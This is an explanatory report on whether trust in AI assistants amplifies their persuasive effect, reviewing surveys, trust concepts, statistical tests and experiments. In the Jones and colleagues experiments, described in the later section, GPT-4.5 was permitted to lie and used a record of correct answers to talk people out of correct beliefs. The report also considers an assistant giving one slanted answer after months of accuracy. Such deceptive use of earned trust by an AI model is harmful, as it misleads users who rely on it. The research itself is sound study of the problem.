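# Does Trust in AI Assistants Make Them More Persuasive, and Who Answers for Their Influence?

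## What trust, reliance and persuasion are, and how to test whether one amplifies another

AI assistants are programs that answer questions and give advice in ordinary conversation. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are the best known. Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on a vast amount of writing to produce text. People use assistants to look things up, draft letters and, increasingly, help them make up their minds about a symptom, a pension or a quarrel with a sister. Usually one person talks with one program, and nobody else reads the conversation as it happens.

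Suppose someone asks an assistant whether to buy the extended warranty on a washing machine. The assistant recommends it and gives two reasons, and the person buys it without looking anything up. The next day the same person asks whether the city should charge drivers to enter the centre, and comes away more in favour of the charge. Trust in the assistant may have made its reasons more persuasive, but there are other explanations. The reasons may have been good enough to persuade anyone, whoever gave them, or the person may not trust the assistant much and just didn't bother to check. If the same reasons on an unknown website would not have persuaded the person, then trust made the argument more persuasive. Telling these cases apart requires clear definitions and some statistics.

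External accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct, such as giving advice that turns out bad or slanted, to an independent body that can question it and impose consequences. According to ABC News' *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* (2026), certified financial planners have a legal responsibility to give suitable advice, but AI tools do not.

### How many people ask, and how many say they trust the answer

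Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49% of American adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and that 24% use one every day. Looking for information is the most common purpose (42% of all adults), while 20% use chatbots for medical advice and 10% for emotional support or advice. A month later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reported 20% for medical advice, and 15% for personal advice.

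Estimates of daily chatbot use vary widely. AP-NORC (2026) found that 11% of adults used chatbots daily in the summer of 2026, up from 6% in 2024 but less than half of Pew's figure. The AP-NORC survey was about where people get information, and this narrower focus may explain part of the gap.

Most Americans say they don't much trust information from AI. In a Quinnipiac University poll, only 21% said they can trust it most or almost all of the time, while 76% chose "only some of the time" or "hardly ever". About half of AP-NORC's respondents were not very or not at all confident that the information is reliable. But trust and use don't always match, as financial advice shows. In a Gallup survey that ABC News reported, about one in five of the Americans who had sought financial advice in the past year had turned to AI, yet only 3% of all adults trusted its expertise "a great deal". Some eight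 in ten adults had at least some confidence in human advisers, but only a third of those seeking advice went to one. An AI assistant is cheaper than a human adviser and always available.

These percentages combine users with non-users, who trust the tools much less, so low overall figures don't show that trust is too rare to matter. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 20% of people across its international sample trust news from chatbots, but the share is 44% among chatbot users and 17% among everyone else. The pattern is similar for health information. In Pew figures reported by Healthcare Dive, 45% of people who used AI tools often or extremely often called the information highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who used them sometimes or rarely. Neither comparison shows whether people use assistants because they trust them or come to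 trust them through use.

Asking people about "AI information" in general is also a poor guide to how they treat a particular answer. Whether they check the source is a better guide. Across 27 markets, the Reuters Institute found that 9% of people use chatbots for news and 4% of people always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source. So roughly half the users do not regularly check the source. These figures are self-reported and therefore unreliable, but they fit poorly with the idea that users distrust everything they read.

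### Trust and its two parts

Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, start from a standard psychological definition of trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability because one expects good things of another's intentions or behaviour. Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, writing about organisations in 1995, named three grounds for such trust, which are the other party's apparent ability, benevolence and integrity. John Lee and Katrina See applied the idea to machines in 2004. They treated trust as the attitude that connects a user's beliefs about an automated system with the intention to rely on it, and argued that it guides people most where they cannot fully understand the system. This is relevant to AI assistants because few users can see how an assistant arrives at its answers.

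Users make themselves vulnerable to an assistant mostly by not checking what it says, so trust here means a user's willingness to depend on an assistant without checking. Its two parts are *competence trust*, the belief that the assistant is able and usually right, and *benevolence trust*, the belief that it means well and serves the user. Integrity, which Mayer and his co-authors define as keeping to principles that the trusting person accepts, is hard to separate from benevolence in software, so benevolence trust includes it here.

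A buyer can have one part without the other. The person with the washing machine might think the assistant knows a great deal about warranties but suspect that somebody earns a commission on them. Surveys show a related split between trust in the assistant and trust in its provider, the company that builds or runs it. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, an international survey, 58% of people trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. But the Collective Intelligence Project also found that people rate AI companies as less trustworthy than traditional corporations. In the United States, 59% of adults told Pew Research Center that they had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

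A user may feel that the assistant is on their side while doubting the firm that decides how it behaves, because much of that feeling comes from the conversation itself. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), at Elon University, found that 27% of American adult internet users have social and emotional interactions with AI systems, and that a third of those users consider the AI a friend. Gulati and Oliver argue that people should instead think of the assistant as a highly skilled salesperson whose objectives are set by the deploying organisation. They say that fluent language and apparent empathy raise trust but are not evidence that the assistant serves the user. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often the interests of users and companies diverge, but they do identify where benevolence trust is most likely to be misplaced.

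Researchers' questionnaires do not always match this division. Many studies measure "emotional", "moral" or "human-like" trust instead of benevolence trust. For example, *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) adapted its measures of "competent" and "emotional" trust from earlier work on product-recommendation software by Sherrie Komiak and Izak Benbasat. In that earlier work, emotional trust means feeling secure and comfortable relying on the software. People can feel comfortable relying on a kitchen scale without thinking it has any intentions, so results about emotional trust are only rough evidence about benevolence trust.

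### Reliance and persuasion

*Reliance* is following the assistant's advice in a decision, whether or not the user says they trust it. The Americans who take financial guidance from AI without much confidence in it still rely on it. *Persuasion* is a change in a person's belief or attitude caused by a message or conversation.

Yazan and colleagues measured both persuasion and reliance in an experiment with 407 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read a story about a fictional city that faces flooding, in which experts recommend setting money aside for the risks of a new flood-barrier system. They approved or rejected that budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts, and answered both questions again. The researchers counted a fall in confidence as persuasion and a switch from approving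 the budget to rejecting it as reliance.

The size of a change in attitude does not by itself determine whether a decision changes. Someone whose confidence falls from 90 to 65 may still approve the budget, while someone wavering at 51 may need only a small change to switch. Neither measure shows whether the advice was good, and the flood story was designed so that neither side had the correct answer.

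Authors also use the word "trust" for different things. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss two-choice reasoning questions with an adviser. The researchers recorded how far participants' confidence moved towards the adviser's answer and whether participants came to agree with it. The paper's percentages for how often participants trusted an assistant measure what they did with the advice. In this report, that is reliance, which may or may not reflect trust.

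### What psychologists learned from human sources

The idea that trust strengthens a message is much older than AI. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss published an experiment in which students read identical articles attributed to different sources. Some students believed that an article on whether atomic submarines were feasible came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. More students moved towards an article's position when the source was credible, although both groups learned the facts about equally well. Some weeks later the difference had largely disappeared. Hovland and Weiss thought that readers still remembered the content but had stopped connecting it with its source.

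*Source credibility* is psychologists' term for how expert and trustworthy the source of a message seems to its audience. Chanthika Pornpitakpan's 2004 review of five decades of research found that credible sources generally persuaded more, but how much more depended on the message and the audience. When people already agreed with the message, a less credible source sometimes did just as well or better, perhaps because people supplied supporting arguments of their own.

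Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed the elaboration likelihood model to explain why the effect varies. In this model, people can reach a new opinion by the *central route*, thinking through the arguments, or by the *peripheral route*, going by a cue such as the speaker's expertise. Central-route changes tend to last longer. In an experiment published with Rachel Goldman in 1981, they told students that their university might introduce a compulsory final exam. Students who thought the exam would come soon enough to affect them responded mainly to the strength of the arguments. Those who thought it was ten years off responded more to whether the proposal came from an expert body.

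This suggests that trust in an assistant matters most when the user knows little about the subject or has little at stake. Someone comparing warranties late at night is more likely to be swayed by it than an appliance engineer. But trust may also affect how hard a person thinks. Jones and colleagues considered the possibility that an unhelpful assistant would make people wary, so that they examined each claim more closely. If so, competence trust gives the user a reason to accept the answer and also removes a reason to scrutinise it.

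Only experiments can show how much of this applies to AI assistants. The students in Hovland and Weiss's study read a printed article and could not argue back, whereas an assistant can reply to every objection. Skilful conversation might make the source's credibility matter less.

### Weight on advice

Psychologists who study advice have a standard procedure, the *judge-advisor system*. A participant, the judge, gives an initial answer, hears from an adviser, and gives a final answer. Where the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the *weight on advice*:

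weight on advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that their washing machine will break down within five years. The assistant puts the chance at 80%, and the person revises their estimate to 60%. The weight they gave the advice is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. A weight of 0.5 doesn't by itself show gullibility, because averaging two independent estimates is often sensible.

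The measure corrects for the distance between the initial answer and the advice. A person who starts at 70 and moves to 75 after the same advice also has a weight of 0.5, though the shift is only 5 percentage points instead of 20. Studies that report shifts can therefore rank the same people differently from studies that report weights. The formula is also unreliable when the initial answer is close to the advice. Someone who moves from 78 to 82 after advice of 80 gets a weight of 2, which is large but almost meaningless. If the initial answer equals the advice, the weight can't be computed.

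A bigger limitation is that much of what assistants offer isn't numerical. An argument for charging drivers to enter the city centre, for example, has no position on a 0–100 scale. Jones and colleagues point out that research on advisers has tended to use numerical estimates or binary choices, and has dealt almost entirely with human advisers. For open conversation, researchers usually measure only how far a person's view shifts.

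### The test for amplification

*Amplification* means that the same message moves people further when they trust its source more. Statisticians call it moderation. To test for it, one needs people who have the persuasive conversation and people who don't, with high and low trust in both groups. The model is

shift = b0 + b1·conversation + b2·trust + b3·conversation×trust

Here *shift* is how far a person moves towards the assistant's position, in percentage points. *Conversation* is 1 for people who discuss the topic with the assistant and 0 for a control group who chat about something unrelated. *Trust* can be a score on a scale, but 0 for low and 1 for high is easiest to follow. Some invented averages show what each term does.

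| Average shift, in percentage points (invented) | Low trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated conversation | 1 | 2 |
| Persuasive conversation | 7 | 12 |

In the control group, people with low trust move 1 point, perhaps because being asked twice made them reconsider, so b0 is 1. The persuasive conversation adds 6 points for them, so b1 is 6. High-trust people in the control group move 1 point more than low-trust people, so b2 is 1. For high-trust people, the persuasive conversation adds 10 points, from 2 to 12. The *interaction term*, b3, is the difference between 10 and 6, so trust has amplified the conversation's effect by 4 points.

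The control group is easy to leave out, but without it a researcher sees only that trusting people moved 12 points and distrustful people 7. The 5-point difference is b2 plus b3, and part of it would have appeared without any persuasive conversation. The error is small in this example, but it grows if trusting people's opinions also drift more between measurements.

Detecting an interaction also takes more participants than detecting an average effect. With four equal groups and similar variation in each, the uncertainty around the interaction, b3, is twice the uncertainty around the conversation's average effect. An interaction as large as the average effect would therefore need four times as many participants. In the table, the interaction is 4 points and the average effect is 8, so it would need sixteen times as many. If 100 people are enough to show that the conversation works, showing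 that trust amplifies its effect takes about 1,600. A finding of "no significant interaction" in a modest experiment is therefore weak evidence that trust makes no difference.

Jones and colleagues observe that most experiments on AI persuasion have used short encounters with an anonymous assistant, whereas people outside the laboratory return to the same one repeatedly. If familiarity builds trust and trust amplifies persuasion, those experiments underestimate how persuasive a familiar assistant can be. They would overestimate it if people learn over time which assistants are worth listening to.

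### Why amplification is not mediation

*Mediation* is a different claim. It means that a feature of the assistant raises trust, which in turn causes the persuasion. Suppose a warmer tone raises trust by half a point on a seven-point scale, and each point of trust adds 4 percentage points to the shift. The tone then has an indirect effect of 0.5 × 4 = 2 percentage points through trust. It may also have effects that bypass trust, for example by keeping people reading.

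If a feature raises trust, and trust makes the conversation more persuasive, then part of the feature's effect on persuasion works through trust, which is called mediation. But finding no mediation doesn't show that trust has no amplifying effect, because the feature may not have changed trust. Yazan and colleagues tested whether a warm tone, or explanations framed around the participant's own background, worked through trust. They found no sign of it, but neither feature had detectably changed trust. The result is fair for emojis, praise and personal references, but it leaves open whether trust from another source, such as months of good answers or a well-known brand, would have made the same arguments more persuasive.

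A further difficulty is that participants in that experiment filled in the trust questionnaire after they had talked to the assistant and made their second decision. If people who shifted further also report more competence trust, trust may have opened them to the argument. But the argument may equally have raised their trust, since people who have just come round to the assistant's view have good reason to think it competent. Something else may also have caused both. Frequent chatbot users and agreeable people reported more trust in this sample, for instance, and although the researchers adjusted for those traits, they could not adjust for everything. Yazan and colleagues acknowledge that the associations "do not establish trust as a mechanism".

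Asking about trust before the conversation rules out one of these explanations, because a later change of mind cannot raise an earlier score. It doesn't remove the background differences between trusting and distrustful people. Randomly assigning the assistant's tone makes the comparison between tones fair, but it doesn't remove those differences either, because people's trust still varies for their own reasons.

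The stronger method is to assign the grounds for trust at random. A researcher can tell a random half of the participants that the assistant is an expert system, or have it answer four questions in a row correctly for them before the test question, and then give everyone the same argument. These manipulations may change more than trust. An "expert" label may make people read more attentively, and four correct answers may teach them something about the subject. A careful experimenter therefore also checks that the label or track record changed trust, preferably before presenting the argument.

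## Experiments that change how credible the assistant seems

To test directly whether trust amplifies persuasion, researchers can keep the assistant the same and change what people believe about it. If the same model with the same instructions persuades people less after they read something that discredits it, the discrediting information is the cause. In a conversation, the assistant's answers will still differ somewhat between groups because wary users write different replies, though distrust would also have this effect outside the laboratory.

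### A warning that the assistant favours the other party

The largest of these experiments, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Participants rated their agreement with the belief from 0 to 4, discussed it with ChatGPT for three rounds, and rated their agreement again. ChatGPT had instructions to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making anything up.

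Just before the conversation, each participant saw one of four randomly assigned screens. The study's preprint, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), reproduces their wording.

- **Control:** a waiting screen with no information.
- **Undirected warning:** a note that no AI system is perfectly neutral, that companies try to reduce bias, and that users should treat the answers as helpful but not definitive.
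- **Light warning:** Republicans read that ChatGPT's training data leaned left and Democrats that it leaned right, so that its answers might "inadvertently" favour the other side.
- **Strong warning:** a similar text, plus true facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated to Democrats. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. A photograph showed him with a leading politician from the party the participant opposed.

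In the control group, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on average. The undirected warning changed this by only 0.03 points. Agreement fell by 0.93 points after the light warning and 0.86 after the strong one. The strong warning therefore reduced persuasion by 0.34 points, or 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%).

The strong warning reduced complete changes of mind more steeply. Among people who had agreed strongly with the mistaken belief, 34.4% of the control group abandoned it altogether, compared with 22.1% of those given the warning. Each reversal is a drop of at least 3 points on the scale, so if 12 people in every 100 stay put instead of reversing, the group's average shift shrinks by about 0.4 points, as much as the whole average effect. The warning may therefore have worked mainly by keeping a minority from switching sides, and much less by slightly reducing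 everyone's shift.

Everyone in this experiment had the persuasive conversation, and no group chatted about something unrelated, so in the terms of the earlier model the comparison gives b2 plus b3, not b3 alone. That probably matters little here, because a paragraph about ChatGPT's training data seems unlikely to change anyone's view of rent control without the conversation. The strong warning might have rallied people to their party's position, but DiGiuseppe and Robison found that its effect persisted whether or not the mistaken belief matched that position.

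The missing group matters more for the percentage. The researchers selected people who agreed at least moderately with the belief, and some of them would probably have given a lower rating the second time anyway. Suppose that accounted for 0.20 of the 1.20 points. The conversation's own effect would then be 1.00 point without a warning and 0.66 with one, which is 34% less, so the 28% figure is, if anything, an underestimate.

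### What the warning changed

A discredited source might lose influence because people stop paying attention, dismiss its evidence, or argue back. To see which happened, DiGiuseppe and Robison had a language model compare the conversations two at a time and judge which participant was more argumentative and which was more dismissive. The language model compared each conversation about 60 times on each question, and a statistical model converted these judgments into scores.

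People who had read the strong warning wrote more and argued more. There was little sign that they gave up on the conversation or became more dismissive, although the dismissiveness scores were less reliable. The warning made them work harder at disagreeing, which is not what one would expect if they had used the assistant's bias as a shortcut to avoid thinking.

The warning lowered participants' general trust in chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much people differ from one another), less than half the 0.22 SD drop in persuasion. For general trust to explain the whole effect, a one-SD loss of trust would have to reduce persuasion by more than two SD, which is implausible. The trust question was about reliable information, so it comes closest to measuring competence trust. The warnings were about whose side the assistant was on, which is a matter of benevolence trust,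 and the researchers did not measure that directly. They did ask about political bias, and more participants saw ChatGPT as biased against their party after either partisan warning.

### A Chinese label and a null result

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, found no such loss of persuasion when they changed the assistant's stated nationality. Their 403 American participants read about a new chatbot, either DiscoveryAI from an American company or ZhengheAI from a Chinese one, but everyone talked to the same OpenAI model. For three rounds, the chatbot argued against the participant's view on one of two topics: whether some government surveillance is necessary for national security, or whether social media makes people stupid.

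The researchers measured trust before the conversation. Their "human-like trust" scale combines benevolence and integrity, so it is close to benevolence trust as defined here. Human-like trust was 0.26 SD lower for the Chinese chatbot, while "functionality trust", which corresponds to competence trust, was the same for both. Participants moved about 10 points towards the chatbot's position on a 0–100 scale, and the label did not significantly affect how far they moved.

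Because a modest sample can miss a real difference, Liu and colleagues ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a chosen limit. They set the limit at 0.28 SD, the smallest effect their sample could reliably detect, and the test ruled out larger effects. They also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, and found that the data were 12 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one.

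This result isn't conclusive, because the limit of 0.28 SD is 47% of the effect of the conversation itself, which was 0.59 SD. The test would therefore count the two labels as equivalent even if the Chinese one had removed almost half of the chatbot's persuasive effect. A loss of 28%, as in the partisan experiment, would be only 0.17 SD, and an experiment with 403 people has less than a 40% chance of detecting a difference that small. The Bayes factor doesn't solve the problem, because it compares "no difference" with a wide range of possible differences, many of them far larger than 0.17 SD.

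The label also lowered benevolence trust by only 0.26 SD. Even if each SD of benevolence trust added 0.3 SD to persuasion, which would be a strong link, the label would reduce persuasion by only about 0.08 SD. Researchers would need roughly 5,000 participants for the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that a Chinese label does not halve an assistant's influence, but very little evidence about whether benevolence trust amplifies persuasion.

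The conversations support the null result somewhat more strongly. Liu and colleagues had a language model rate the position in each participant message, and the movement from the first message to the third was practically identical under both labels, with differences above 0.20 SD ruled out. But these ratings only loosely matched participants' self-reported attitudes. The survey evidence was also weaker for surveillance, the political topic, than for social media, with Bayes factors of 3.5 and 14. Surveillance is the topic that most resembles the partisan experiment.

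The paper's discussion lists arguing back among the behaviours that were equivalent for the two chatbots, but its data don't establish this. Participants made slightly fewer counterarguments against the Chinese chatbot, and the test showed neither a difference nor equivalence. Open hostility was rare, with only 10 of the 1,209 messages disparaging the chatbot or its origin.

### Human and AI labels

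In other experiments, researchers tell some people that they are talking to a human and others that they are talking to an AI. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts would reject. A language model then tried to talk them out of it in two rounds. Some participants read that their partner was an AI and others that it was an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other beliefs, with no detectable difference between the labels.

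Boissin and colleagues report a Bayes factor of more than 500,000 to 1 in favour of a model that leaves out both the label and the tone of the conversation. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the comparison tests six terms at once: the label, the tone and four interactions. Spread evenly, the evidence against each term is about 9 to 1. The manipulation was also weak. In the "expert" group, only 45% of participants later described their partner in clearly human terms, while 21% suspected an AI and the rest wrote too little to tell.

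The word "expert" suggests both a person and knowledge. Goel and co-authors separated the two in *Artificial Influence?*, a preprint with 1,690 Americans who held false or unsupported beliefs. Everyone who had a conversation talked to the same version of ChatGPT, but some believed they were talking to a human expert and others to a layperson. In *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, an article about the study, Goel (2025) reports that the expert label increased belief change and the ChatGPT label did not. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that raising credibility, and not only lowering it, can affect how much a conversation changes people's beliefs.

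The preprint also examined whether people who saw AI as more neutral changed their minds more. As DiGiuseppe and Robison point out, it measured those beliefs without manipulating them, so background differences between people could explain any link.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that a chatbot was less persuasive when labelled as AI than when labelled as human, the reverse of what they expected. Participants had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. The chatbot reduced their confidence in the theory by 7.1 points out of 100 with the AI label and by 12.9 points with the same instructions and a human label. The supposed humans were a communication student, a journalist and a social worker in training, so medical expertise can't explain the advantage. Participants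 rated them as more neutral than the AI, and in a mediation analysis this accounted for 3.9 points of the 5.9-point difference between the labels. However, participants rated neutrality only after the conversation, so being persuaded may have raised their ratings.

The size of that gap depends on who was excluded. Ballot and colleagues dropped 87 people from the human-label group because they doubted that they were talking to a human, which left about 182. People who saw through the deception may also be harder to persuade. If none of the 87 had changed their views, including them would lower the human-label average from 12.9 to about 8.8 points, and most of the advantage would disappear. If they had moved as much as people in the AI group, an advantage of about 4 points would remain. The direction of the result is fairly credible, but "nearly twice as effective" probably overstates the effect.

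On everyday questions, the AI label seems to have the opposite effect. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes experiments, published with S. Jung, in which participants debated matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against the participant's view, but the researchers told some participants they were debating an AI chatbot and others that they were debating another participant. Those who believed they were debating an AI argued less and changed their minds more. They used fewer negations, words such as "but" and "however", and statements defending their own position.

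Tomaino attributes this to a belief that an AI's opinions are fixed, which makes arguing with it seem pointless. Three variations support this explanation. When the researchers told participants that the AI could change its mind, they argued more and its advantage shrank. The same happened when participants had the explicit goal of persuading their partner. The advantage disappeared when participants received a message they could not answer. That fits *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), in which written messages were about equally persuasive with an AI label, a human label or no label.

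### Why the results differ

One explanation is that people discount an assistant when they think it is against them, but not merely because it is foreign or artificial. The best evidence comes from the partisan experiment, where a general caution about bias had no effect, but a warning that the assistant was biased against the participant's own party cut persuasion by about a quarter. Users of the Chinese chatbot had no comparable reason for suspicion, because it argued against whatever they believed, on topics where China had no obvious stake.

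However, the direction in which the assistant leans seems to matter even without hostile intent. The light warning described a side effect of training data, with no suggestion that anyone was trying to mislead. Adding Altman's politics, which comes closer to suggesting a motive, increased the loss only from 0.27 to 0.34 points, a difference too small for this experiment to distinguish from zero.

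General distrust of AI may do little by itself to reduce its influence. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 participants in total. Discrediting AI before participants read a misleading article lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence.

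Another explanation is that credibility affects persuasion when it changes how much people argue back. If so, persuasion should fall where people argue back more, and the experiments mostly fit that prediction.

| Experiment | What changed | Persuasion | Arguing back |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Strong partisan warning instead of none | 28% lower | Higher |
| Liu and colleagues | Chinese label instead of American | No detectable difference | Inconclusive |
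| Boissin and colleagues | AI label instead of "expert" | No detectable difference | No detectable difference in argumentative wording |
| Ballot and colleagues | AI label instead of human | Lower | No significant difference |
| Tomaino | AI label instead of human | Higher | Lower |

The COVID-19 experiment is harder to explain, because persuasion differed without a clear difference in counterarguing. Participants rated their own counterarguing in a questionnaire, though, and may not have noticed or remembered how much they resisted.

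The partisan experiment cannot show whether arguing caused the resistance. People who remain unconvinced have more to argue about, so failed persuasion may have caused the extra arguing. Tomaino's variations are more informative because they changed people's reasons for arguing, and the AI's advantage changed too. But they concern whether an AI seems open to persuasion, not whether it seems trustworthy. Someone may distrust an assistant and still see no point in arguing with it, in which case distrust would do little to protect them from being persuaded.

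None of these experiments gave people a record of the assistant's right and wrong answers, so the evidence here concerns reputation rather than trust earned through accuracy. Jones and colleagues note that persuasion studies had not systematically varied an AI's stated or observed accuracy.

### How much persuasion survives distrust

After the strong partisan warning, 72% of the original shift remained (0.86 of 1.20 points), with a confidence interval of 60% to 84%. In the COVID-19 experiment, participants were sceptical of vaccines and thought the AI less neutral than a person. A control group, which talked about the fire service, became slightly more confident in their conspiracy theory. Relative to that group, confidence fell by 7.9 points when the source was labelled as AI and by 13.8 points when it was labelled as human, so the less trusted source still had 57% of the effect.

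People's own explanations support the same conclusion. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, found that people who had changed their minds overwhelmingly credited facts, evidence and logic suited to their case. Far fewer mentioned the AI's trustworthiness or expertise. Criticisms of the AI appeared in 22% of the explanations from people whose belief fell by 20 points or less, and in 6% of those from people whose belief fell further. But people don't reliably know what persuaded them, and those who reject an argument have a reason to fault its source. The study also found that trust in AI moderated the effect to some extent, which is consistent with trust modestly amplifying a large effect of the arguments.

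The warning behind the 72% figure was a few sentences long and lowered general trust only slightly. Between a fifth and a quarter of participants could not correctly recall afterwards what bias, if any, they had read about. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much influence would survive deep distrust. Someone who has spent years hearing that an assistant works for the other side might discount what it says far more. The figure also doesn't show what happens when trust rises, which is the worry about familiar assistants. Most of these experiments started from a new or ordinary level of trust and reduced it.

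The protection that distrust did provide was also indiscriminate. In the partisan experiment, ChatGPT was instructed to be truthful and defended the consensus among economists. By that standard, people who resisted it more kept more of their mistaken views. Distrust helps users only when they distrust bad advice more than good advice, and they can't tell from a warning about political bias which answers are wrong.

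Distrust may have a larger effect before a conversation begins. Participants in these experiments had agreed to talk to the assistant, whereas people outside a study can close the window or choose another assistant. After the strong warning, participants were 0.20 SD less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. DiGiuseppe and Robison suggest that on topics such as career advice, perceived partisan bias may matter mainly because it influences which assistant people choose. If users settle on assistants that seem to share their politics, the partisan suspicion that weakened persuasion in this experiment would seldom arise.

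## How trust builds over repeated use, and when it follows accuracy

A researcher can change an assistant's reputation with a paragraph of text, but regular users can judge it on better evidence, such as how often its earlier answers were right. They can use that record only if they learn which answers were right, and they get no such feedback on much of what they ask.

### Five conversations with one adviser

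Jones and colleagues tested how much this matters in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe drops a rock overboard (it falls). The questions were hard, and participants in the first experiment got about half of them right.

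Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it to argue for an answer they had chosen and allowed it to lie. To give it a track record, they randomly assigned it to argue for the correct answer in all four of the first four conversations, in two or in none. The fifth conversation was the test, in which the adviser always argued against the participant's own answer.

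In Experiment 1, the 123 students received *ground-truth feedback*, meaning that soon after each conversation they learned from a source other than the adviser whether its answer was right. They were then tested on a question they had felt unsure about. When the adviser had been right all four times, 95% of participants took its answer, compared with 80% when it had been right twice and 61% when it had always been wrong. Given how unsure they were, about 40% would have switched by chance, so even an adviser that had always been wrong still had some influence.

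Experiment 2 was the same except that nobody gave the 128 students any feedback. The adviser's record then made no difference at all.

Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to feedback or no feedback, and gave the adviser the much harder task of talking them out of a correct answer that they held with 95% confidence on average. With feedback, an adviser that had always been right succeeded 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong succeeded 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. The 10-point gap in favour of the wrong adviser could easily be chance, so it isn't evidence that errors make an assistant more persuasive. But the results do show that errors did little to reduce the adviser's persuasiveness when nobody pointed them out.

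| Share who took the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: unsure of own answer, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: unsure of own answer, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: sure of own answer, feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3: sure of own answer, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |
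| Experiment 4: AI adviser, feedback | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| Experiment 4: human adviser, feedback | 51% | 45% | not tested |

Feedback protected people from bad advisers, but it also made it easier for a good adviser to mislead them. In Experiment 3, it raised the good adviser's success rate from 38% to 67% on a question where that adviser argued for a falsehood. With about 50 people in each group, the 29-point difference is unlikely to be chance. Learning that the adviser had been right four times made people more willing to give up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. Feedback makes trust follow past accuracy, which helps users as long as the next answer is as accurate as the earlier ones. If an assistant were right for months and then gave a slanted answer to a single question, users would trust that answer because of the earlier ones.

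This is also the best available evidence that competence trust amplifies persuasion, because the researchers randomly assigned the grounds for trust. They estimated that only about 3% of participants in Experiment 3 would have abandoned such a confident answer by chance. Nearly all of the 46-point gap between the trusted and the discredited adviser must therefore come from how people responded to the adviser's messages. The messages weren't identical, since the model could refer to earlier conversations, but in both cases it had the same instructions and the same kind of false answer to defend.

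It is less clear whether trust made the arguments more convincing or only made the adviser's answer seem more likely to be right. Half the participants in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line hint giving the adviser's answer, with no conversation. With feedback, 25% followed hints from a source that had always been right, and 6% followed hints from one that had always been wrong. Conversation raised these rates by 42 points when the record was good (67 − 25) and by 15 points when it was bad (21 − 6). The 27-point difference between these gains is hard to interpret because percentages close to zero have little room to fall. Jones and colleagues compared odds instead and found no significant interaction. A good record multiplied the odds of success by roughly eight in conversation and roughly five for hints. The same comparison on participants' confidence ratings was on the border of significance.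 A record of being right is enough on its own to make some people follow a source, but how much conversation adds to that effect is still uncertain.

### How far a record should move a user

A small calculation shows how a careful user would learn from such a record. Statisticians often describe a belief about a success rate with a *Beta distribution*, written Beta(a, b), where a and b work like counts of right and wrong answers and the mean is a / (a + b). A user who starts at Beta(8, 2) expects the adviser to be right 80% of the time, and holds that belief about as firmly as if they had seen it give eight right answers and two wrong ones. Each further correct answer adds 1 to a, and each error adds 1 to b.

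| What the user learns | Belief | Expected reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because there is no feedback | Beta(8, 2) | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| The adviser made four errors | Beta(8, 6) | 8/14 = 0.57 |
| The adviser was right four times | Beta(12, 2) | 12/14 = 0.86 |

Without feedback, the user's estimate of the adviser's reliability stays at 0.80 however often the adviser is wrong. When the user learns whether each answer was right, four errors lower the estimate by 23 percentage points, while four correct answers raise it by only 6. Errors change the estimate much more because the user already expected most answers to be right.

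To turn this into a decision, suppose the user thinks there is a 60% chance that their own answer is right, and the adviser disagrees. If the two make their mistakes independently, the odds that the adviser is right are

(reliability / (1 − reliability)) × (0.4 / 0.6)

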